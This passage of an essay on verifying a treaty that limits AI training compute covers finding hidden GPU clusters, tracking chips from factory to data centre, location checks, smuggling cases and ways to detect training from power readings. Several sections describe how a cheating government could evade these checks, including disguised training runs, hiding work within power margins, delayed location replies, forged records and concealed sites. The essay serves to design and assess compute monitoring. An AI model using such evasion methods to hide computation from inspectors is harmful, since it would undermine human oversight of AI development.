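The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues also provide a much slower timetable for the search. They expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding every cluster down to 16 H100-equivalents would take two years.

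These dates are close to the time each cluster size needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 11.7 days and should be found by day 10, while one of 100 chips needs 117 days and should be found by day 100. For clusters of exactly these sizes, inspectors would arrive just before the owner could finish a banned run.

Most clusters are somewhere in between, and the timetable works much less well for them. A cluster of 999 chips isn't due to be found until day 100, but it could reach the limit on day 12 and perform more than eight times the banned amount of computation before inspectors arrived. A cluster of 99 chips could reach the limit in about four months. If it ran undisturbed for the full two years, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. These figures assume that the owner waits for the treaty to take effect before starting.

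A cluster of 99 chips is probably not an emergency, since people can already download models trained at a similar scale. A cluster of 100,000 hidden H100s is a greater worry because it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in the same four months, so it makes sense to search for the largest sites first.

The conflict between the two deadlines matters more for the treaty. Honest owners could probably report their clusters within 120 days, but the treaty also makes governments responsible for clusters that dishonest owners don't report. If Scher and colleagues' forecast is right, nearly every member with a sizeable AI industry would be in breach on day 121, however hard it had tried. A government that was hiding clusters could then point out that other members had missed some too.

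It would be better to give owners 120 days to report and governments longer to find the clusters that owners conceal. Scher and colleagues consider a similar scheme with a separate deadline for each size of cluster. Owners would have ten days for clusters above 100,000 chips, thirty more for those above 10,000, and so on. They compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, which were hard to detect. However, a state would have more time to hide its smaller clusters before anybody had the right to ask about them.

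### What if a government hides them on purpose?

Most of the figures above assume that the owner has made little effort to disguise the site. A government could try much harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The obvious place to hide a data centre is underground, but it would still have to release heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising against concealed data centres for this reason. Large power lines are easy to see from above, and burying them takes a long time and is visible to satellites. Sensors that detect vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm that a site exists, but they have to be close to it, so inspectors would already need to suspect the location.

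A state might also try to hide chips on the seabed, where Microsoft and a Chinese company, Highlander, have run small data centres. Teague and colleagues looked at whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not notice the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which they can't easily do inside a sealed steel capsule under the sea. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

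The project would also be conspicuous during construction. Only some 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes much the same skills as building the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think an underground site or a disguised factory is a more likely choice. Any of these sites would be easier to detect during construction than afterward, so satellite images from before the treaty would help.

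Chips could also be hidden inside a known data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips concealed in a secret room, in an area that supposedly has none, or in plain sight among the declared ones. Satellites would be nearly useless because the site already has a substation and cooling towers. Adding 5,000 chips to a site with 100,000 would raise its electricity use by only about 5%. Inspectors would have to count the chips, check their serial numbers and compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do.

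### How likely is it that somebody would notice?

Very few estimates of the chance of catching a secret project have been published, and those are guesses rather than test results. In the online discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader cited a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project, and a reply noted that this figure did not allow for detection. Elsewhere, one of the plan's authors said that the scenario assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of a world total of some 200 million in 2029, and thought that others would very likely detect a project of that size. Another commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a secret project at over 70%, assuming that governments had already shown they were serious by dismantling chip production.

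Combining several methods improves the odds. Suppose that each method has a probability *p* of finding a certain hidden site, and that the methods succeed or fail independently. The chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five methods (say sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and tips) each had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a figure used only for illustration, all five would miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of finding it would therefore be about 83%. Methods that are rather weak individually can be fairly strong together, and those odds might well deter a government thinking of cheating.

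The methods are not independent, so one careful plan can make all five fail together. A cheat who builds underground and generates his own power may avoid detection by both satellites and electricity records, and a government can also choose staff who are unlikely to talk.

Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and each method has a 55% chance of finding a careless project but only a 5% chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 30%, so someone who knew only the average would calculate that the five methods together would find 83% of projects. In fact, they would find 98% of the careless projects and 23% of the careful ones, or about 60% overall. The careful projects are also likely to be the most dangerous, because they belong to states with the money to buy a lot of chips. More satellites would do little to find them, but a foreign supplier's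 sales records might help, because the cheating state can't influence those records.

Searching for longer has the same weakness. If satellites miss a site this year because it is inside a mountain, they will probably miss it next year too. A 20% chance of discovery each year would add up to 67% over five years only if each year's chance were independent of the others. New evidence is more likely to come from something that changes, such as an employee who leaves or a delivery of spare parts.

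The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a method wrongly picked out 1% of ordinary buildings, it would produce 300 false leads among 30,000 buildings of similar size, and the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Verifiers could wait until two methods pointed to the same site, but in the example with five independent methods at 30% each, this would lower the chance of detection from 83% to 47%. Much of the work would therefore go into ruling sites out with little effort, for instance by asking the owner of a cold-storage warehouse for photographs and a few invoices.

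Partly because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking chips and less on finding secret data centres. A government can choose where to put a building and how to disguise it, but it has to get the chips from one of a few manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if no new chips could reach hidden sites, verifiers would need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. The hidden stock would shrink as those chips wore out.

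## How would new chips be tracked from the factory onward?

Governments could count new AI chips most easily at the factory, before anyone can hide them. Under the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would monitor the few factories able to make these chips and track each new chip until it was running in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

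Scher and colleagues describe a narrow supply chain in late 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips but relied on other companies to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants could run the process that most AI chips used. ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

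The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Counting a batch of chips

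An H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, and about 63 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Each H100 also needs five stacks of HBM. The table follows an imaginary batch of 1,000 wafers, with made-up failure rates because manufacturers keep the real ones secret.

| Stage | What inspectors can count | Example batch |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sets of masks, the patterned plates used to print a chip | 1 set |
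| Fabrication | Wafers, working processors and failures | 1,000 wafers with 63,000 processors, of which 44,000 work |
| Memory | Stacks of HBM delivered | 220,000 |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | Finished chips and failures | 43,000 finished, 1,000 failed |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers in each server | 5,375 servers with eight chips each |
| Sale and transport | Buyers, shipments and receipts | 5,375 servers |
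| Installation | Chips in the racks | 43,000 |
| Destruction | Dead chips and certificates | Eventually, all 43,000 |

The obvious way for a factory to cheat is to overstate how many processors failed. If 50,000 worked and it reported 44,000, it could secretly divert the other 6,000. But those 6,000 would need 30,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would appear in the memory company's records. The factory would need accomplices at that company and at the packaging plant (unless it does its own packaging, as TSMC often does), as well as someone to build the servers. Inspectors could make this harder by counting the failed processors and watching their destruction.

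Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring HBM production, processor fabrication and every later stage, along with key equipment such as EUV machines. The same plants also make phone chips, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart. AI chips have much more HBM, and they have large circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, so inspectors would probably need to see the designs or take some samples apart. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so inspectors who looked only for HBM would miss them.

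### China's own supply chain

Comparing processors with memory works best when they come from different countries, but China is trying to make both. Huawei sells the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its own chips, and the draft lists this system as an example of a covered cluster. HBM is made from a type of memory called DRAM. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, is aiming for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

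China was still buying a lot of foreign equipment in 2026. ASML expected about 20% of its revenue that year to come from China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines there, so Chinese factories have had to print advanced chips with older machines, which is slower and wastes more silicon. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales further and require companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines that China already has. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so the servicing rule would give foreign governments some influence over existing factories.

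If China could eventually make everything it needs to produce chips, other countries would learn very little about its output from foreign suppliers' records. They would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

The draft would also control who may buy chipmaking equipment. Any transfer of it, even within one country, would need the consensus of the executive council, whereas AI chips could move between members with a presumption of approval. The United States and China could therefore each veto the other's purchase of a lithography machine. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a country could join the treaty, build factories and then leave with the means to make chips for a long time, whereas chips themselves last only a few years. China might reasonably object that this rule would make its present disadvantage permanent.

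Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither AI chips nor chipmaking equipment. They would also need authorisation to buy non-AI chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, which include the processors in phones and many cars. These restrictions would give countries a strong reason to join, but they would also affect trade well beyond AI.

### Monitor production, stop it or destroy the stock?

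A treaty could let factories keep making AI chips under monitoring, ban their production, or require the destruction of existing chips. These policies differ most in their effect on breakout time, which is how long a government would take to build a superintelligence after deciding to violate the treaty.

Nobody knows how much computation that would take. Suppose it took 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's limit, and that a government had a million H100s in declared facilities. At half their rated speed, its chips would need:

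| Policy | What the government has when it decides to cheat | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Production continues under monitoring | 1,000,000 chips | 12 days |
| Production stops, and half the chips have since worn out | 500,000 chips | 23 days |
| The stock is destroyed, but the factories make other products | No AI chips | A little over 6 months |
| The stock is destroyed and the factories are dismantled | No AI chips or factories | Years |

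The third row assumes that the factories deliver their first 100,000 chips after four months and another 100,000 every month after that. The times in all four rows exclude failed attempts and research time. Better algorithms would shorten all four times.

A ban on production does little to lengthen breakout time at first because it leaves existing chips alone. Its main advantage is that there are no new chips to divert. Society would lose whatever useful work new chips could have done, and inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chips. The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It suggests this policy as an alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

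Destroying the stock gives other countries much more time to respond, but only if everyone destroys all their chips. A government that secretly kept 100,000 H100s could finish in about four months, before an honest country could restart its factories and do the same. The policy therefore depends heavily on how well inspectors have searched for existing chips.

Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production. They think tracking chips and checking their use is feasible, and they don't think a longer breakout time is clearly worth the loss of all AI chips. To keep breakout time from getting even shorter, their executive council could cap annual production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth.

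I would put more weight on response time than they do.

A government that seized its declared chips would have to expel the inspectors or cut off their cameras, so other countries would know almost at once. In this example, they would then have twelve days to stop that government. Keeping the chips in a few known places makes them easier to disable, but members would need to agree beforehand on who would act and how.

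### Moving and scrapping chips

The draft would require 14 days' notice for every move of AI chips, even within one country. The technical body would have to approve each move, and inspectors could watch it. For a shipment abroad, both governments would also agree with the technical body on the route, who holds the chips on the way and how the recipient confirms their arrival. In an emergency, such as a flood, the owner could move the chips first, and the government would report the move as soon as practicable. The technical body would then check that the move happened as reported.

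These records allow a simple calculation at every site:

chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed = chips that should be there

A data centre that began with 20,000 chips, received 3,000, sent away 1,000 and destroyed 500 should have 21,500. If inspectors find 21,440, then 60 are missing, which is enough for three covered clusters. The serial numbers would identify the missing chips, and the custody records would show who last had them.

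A broken chip would stay in this calculation until the technical body had a certificate that it had been destroyed under oversight and by an approved method. The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex. Nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission, since working memory or processors could be used in another machine.

### How location verification works

Between inspections, a chip could help prove where it is by answering messages over the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several ways to check a chip's location. Satellite navigation can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. The think tank favours timing the chip's replies, which gives a much rougher location but is harder to fake.

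A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms) through optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal can have spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server:

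maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company in Singapore has registered a chip there, but inspectors suspect it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal from a server in Singapore would need at least 26 ms to reach Shenzhen and return, so a reply within 10 ms rules out Shenzhen. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, and with several servers in different places, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

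A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may have moved, the network may be congested or the owner may be deliberately delaying the answer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delays could make the area where the chip could be suspiciously large, perhaps the whole world. Inspectors would then have a reason to visit but wouldn't know where to go.

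IAPS estimates that these methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Real connections are usually slower than the physical limit, so verifiers can narrow the area where a chip could be by assuming typical internet speeds. But a chip on an unusually fast private line could then be farther away than it appears. A sufficiently capable adversary might also extract a chip's secret key, and a chip disconnected from the internet does not reply. IAPS thinks combining the method with a central register of chips would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state adversaries.

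The method suits export controls better than it suits a treaty. Export officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors must also watch for a government moving chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 100 km away. That move adds only about 1 ms to a signal's round trip, which ordinary changes in the network could easily explain. Inspectors would still have to count the chips in declared facilities, but they could use location checks to spot a missing shipment or decide which small site to visit first.

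IAPS estimates that a software-only system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and an engineer it interviewed thought Nvidia could add location verification to existing chips through an update.

### What smuggling has taught

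The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken many there anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million, according to AI Frontiers. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models.

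Investigators can document only a small part of this trade directly. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia processors moving through regional routes between 2022 and 2025, equivalent to about 450 H100s at $30,000 each. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States and Singapore. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted all of its chips there.

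Huang has also said there is no evidence of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. But Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Another of their cases, from November 2025, concerned chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears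 US Senate*. In May the Senate passed his bill to give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips range from tens of thousands to a million, which could equip several hidden sites, each large enough for a banned training run. That is a serious warning for a treaty, but export controls are much weaker than the treaty's system would be. A smuggler could set up a company in a permitted country, buy chips and send them on, and American officials had no reliable way of knowing where they went. Under the treaty, the chips would be on a register, both governments would have to account for each shipment, and the buyer would have to show the chips to inspectors. This should stop most commercial smuggling. It would do less against a government that helped the smugglers, especially one that also controlled the factory.

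### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make the United States track some of its exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). People who spoke to Eastland said that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

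News reports disagree about whether the Chip Security Act makes location tracking compulsory: Asianet Newsable says it does, and ZDNet Korea says it does not. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), supports ZDNet Korea's reading. It requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of the act becoming law, but the Commerce Department would choose among several options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might have time to move chips before an auditor arrives. The treaty's challenge inspections would partly address this fair criticism. The act also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which China would certainly want a treaty to cover.

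The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

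Three months before the association's statement, Nvidia had introduced software that could locate its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that this software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was designed to estimate locations partly from network delays. It began as an optional tool for data-centre owners and cannot switch a chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The industry's objection has some force, because software that helps honest owners find their chips has not been shown to withstand smugglers.

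On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which would let them prove the identity and location of their chips to American export officials. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia had shipped about seven million chips of the relevant generations by October 2025, so coverage was probably one or two per cent. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will check locations.

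### What the software reveals, and about whom

A simple location check shows the server's operator which chip replied and roughly how far away it could be, but nothing about the data or programs on it. Critics have compared location verification with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted communications. The comparison seems weak for a check that only times a reply, though owners would have good reason to examine any update that Nvidia installed to run it.

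Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Nvidia says the program is read-only and gathers information about the machine, including its power use, temperature, faults, configuration and how busy its chips and network connections are. It sends this to a service that Nvidia runs. A competitor could learn from these records, for example, how many chips a company has and when it starts a large job. The records do not contain the company's data, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it collects. On Nvidia's newer chips, but not the H100's generation, the software can also verify that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

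A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a customer in another country can rent it over the internet. American rules on such remote access took effect in November 2026. A treaty would need separate checks on what the chips were doing, but these would also take place in data centres.

None of this software needs to run on a home computer. Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre chips, and export controls target chips in the H100's class. The treaty's register would leave out almost every household, and inspectors would have no use for a laptop's location.

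Gaming cards are a difficult case because smugglers evidently see a market for hardware close to what gamers own. The processors that C4ADS traced included Nvidia's AD102 series, which Nvidia uses in both its RTX 4090 gaming card and professional products. But someone filling a warehouse with cards has to buy them by the hundred. Governments could require manufacturers and wholesalers to report bulk orders, and inspectors could visit the buyers, without installing anything on the computer of a person who bought one card to play games.

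## How could inspectors check what chips are doing without reading the data?

A chip can sit in a declared data centre, with the right serial number, and still be training a banned model. Inspectors therefore need to verify how chips are used, and the difficulty depends on what the chips are allowed to do. At a site that is supposed to be shut down, any activity is a violation. At a site that is allowed to run chatbots, inspectors have to tell inference from training. If a site is allowed to run only certain models, they also need to know which model produced each output. Having to learn more about the work puts more commercial and personal information at risk.

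### Chips that are supposed to be off

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start installing cameras when they visit data centres to count chips. Inspectors could also seal the racks and power connections, so that a broken seal would show that someone had opened them. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras that show signs of tampering, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using such cameras at AI sites, with inspectors checking them in person.

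Inspectors could also use a power meter. Ten thousand H100s at full power draw 7 MW before cooling, while unplugged chips draw nothing, so telling them apart doesn't require sophisticated software.

Power readings are less conclusive when chips are idle than when they are unplugged. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an idle A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. Across 10,000 chips, a variation of 33 watts each is 330 kW, enough to run about 470 H100s at full power. A treaty meant to keep chips off should therefore require owners to unplug them.

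Inspectors could use cameras to check that machines stay unplugged. This would reveal almost no secret information, but unplugged machines can't do useful work. The MIRI draft agreement would let most chips keep running, so its inspectors would need other methods.

### Telling training from inference

Training has two stages that inference lacks. After the model produces an answer, the chips work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer. They then update the parameters. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use has no such steady rhythm during inference, because requests arrive unpredictably and the mix of work keeps changing.

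Two 2026 papers tested whether sensors could detect these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings a second during 162 tasks and taught a program to recognise training from them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200, a later version of the H100, and recorded the current ten million times a second.

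Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but with a program that learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It therefore needed no examples of AI training or of ways to disguise it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole site's power use, though only in simulated data.

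| Study | Source of the readings | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 43–87% correct in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cable | One H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
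| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cable | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings caught | At least 99.9% caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for the whole site | Simulated site | At least 96% of five-minute recordings caught | At least 87% of runs caught over a day |

These results are good, but none of the studies tested detection of a large training run in a real data centre. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-2. The site-wide meter detects a regular cycle, so other equipment with a similar cycle would also set it off. Operators and power companies already treat these power swings as an engineering problem, so even an honest operator has a reason to smooth them out.

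Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their most difficult disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters. But they wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, and a government would have time to invent others. Kimpson's method handles new disguises better in principle, because hidden work has to look exactly like the permitted work to avoid detection.

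The system's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If inspectors leave out a permitted task, they soon notice because the system raises constant false alarms. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the system may miss later training. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves to see whether the system flags it, but Kimpson found that a corrupted system could sometimes pass that test.

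The four ways of disguising a training run that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the site-wide simulations, the only disguise that worked would require about two to nearly four times as much computation to train an equally good model. But under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a large slowdown may not protect much. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in 1.2 days, or in under four days with the slowest of the four disguises.

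False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the percentages. Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large run needs many chips, inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together. At the false-alarm rate simulated for the site-wide meter, inspectors watching 1,000 sites would get only about one false alarm a day.

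It also matters who controls the sensor. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter the chip's readings, but today's hardware does not guarantee this when the owner controls all the software. The assumption is more reasonable when a cloud company is checking on its customers. A separate meter would be better for a treaty inspector, though metering every chip would mean installing millions of them.

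The draft allows small training runs and approved medium-sized ones, so even with a perfect training detector, inspectors would still have to find out how much training took place and whether anyone had approved it.

### How much hidden work could a power meter miss?

In tests on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that a site's electricity use only weakly limits how much computation it can hide. Every operation uses some energy, but the amount varies widely. Changing the number format alone altered it by a factor of 13.5, and the values being multiplied could nearly double it.

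Suppose inspectors know that the declared work really ran in a 16-bit format. It could then have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could explain, so an operator whose work is at the cheap end has energy to spare:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) + uncertainty about idle power use) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

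The chip also needs time to do the hidden work. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Energy would then allow hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster format. The remaining time allows the same amount, so the meter would not rule out any hidden work that the chip had time to do.

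That calculation combines every possible advantage for the cheater. The hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing. In an actual trial, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy limit.

The bound would fall to about 6% if inspectors knew the chip's clock speed and could re-run the declared work to measure its actual energy use, and if the hidden work resembled the parts of a real AI model that the researchers tested. But outsiders currently have no reliable way to observe the clock speed, and without it the bound would remain at about 100%.

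If the result for one A100 also held for a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, hiding even 6% of the work could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. A power meter therefore seems more useful for recognising training than for proving that no extra work was done in a busy data centre.

### Limiting the connections between chips

A treaty could make large training runs physically difficult instead of watching for them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers, which are only text, but training a model across several groups would mean exchanging adjustments to its parameters, which takes much more capacity.

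If a group's outside connection carried 100 megabits a second (an illustrative figure), each exchange for a model with eight billion parameters would take about 21 minutes, compared with five seconds at the draft's threshold of 25 gigabits a second. The same connection could carry roughly two million words of plain text a second, easily enough for a chatbot.

Inspectors would check cables and switches without seeing any code, so this is one of the best methods for protecting secrets. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only physical access to the site and minor changes to existing technology.

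Each group could still train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would need about 250 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only about three months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The method would suit a treaty that banned only the largest runs. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would need either another way to watch each group or much smaller groups, which would make it harder to run large models. The method would also be less effective against training techniques that exchange less data.

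Inspectors could also use network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A computer could then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. This reveals far more than a bandwidth limit does, and the data may be encrypted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that tapping every connection would require redesigned hardware, because some links are built into the same package as the chip. Taps farther away are easier to install but miss some of the traffic.

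### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A treaty might allow a chatbot from 2025 but ban a newer one, or allow a model to answer medical questions but not to do AI research. Power readings are too crude to check such rules, so the operator would have to declare which model and code it ran, with what inputs and outputs. Inspectors would pick some segments at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If the declared model does not produce the declared output, the declaration is probably false.

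Suppose inspectors check a fraction *f* of all segments, and *k* segments are false. The chance that they miss every false one is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance that they catch at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

| Fraction checked | 10 false segments | 100 false segments | 1,000 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

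A small sample can work well because a banned run is so large. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. If each segment covers an hour's work on an eight-chip server, the operator would have to falsify about 35,000 segments. Inspectors who checked one in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would re-run about 30 segments a day, which two servers could handle.

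This calculation assumes that the operator must submit its records before learning which segments inspectors will check, that inspectors choose at random, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If each re-run of a false segment had only a 50% chance of exposing it, independent of the other re-runs, the 97% would fall to about 83%. But if the operator could forge segments that always passed, checking more of them wouldn't help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says operators might be able to forge results they never computed, and lists better tests for such forgeries as an open problem.

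Re-running an honestly declared computation may not reproduce its output exactly, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to do this for chatbots. A separate server estimates how likely the declared model was to produce each output, and flags outputs that look too unlikely. The method is meant to stop a thief from smuggling a model's parameters out of a data centre inside its answers.

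In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the output could carry smuggled information, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The paper calculates that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The system also flags software faults and other unexpected behaviour, so it could plausibly detect that a different model had produced the answers.

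Re-running declared work can show that a record is false, but it is less useful when the record leaves something out. A server might finish its declared work in 40 minutes and run a banned project for the next 20, with a record that accurately describes only the first 40. Inspectors would have to notice that the declared work seemed to take too long or use too much electricity. To do that, they would add up all the chip time at the site and check whether the declared work accounts for it, with the margins of error that Kimpson and colleagues found.

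### Security features inside the chip

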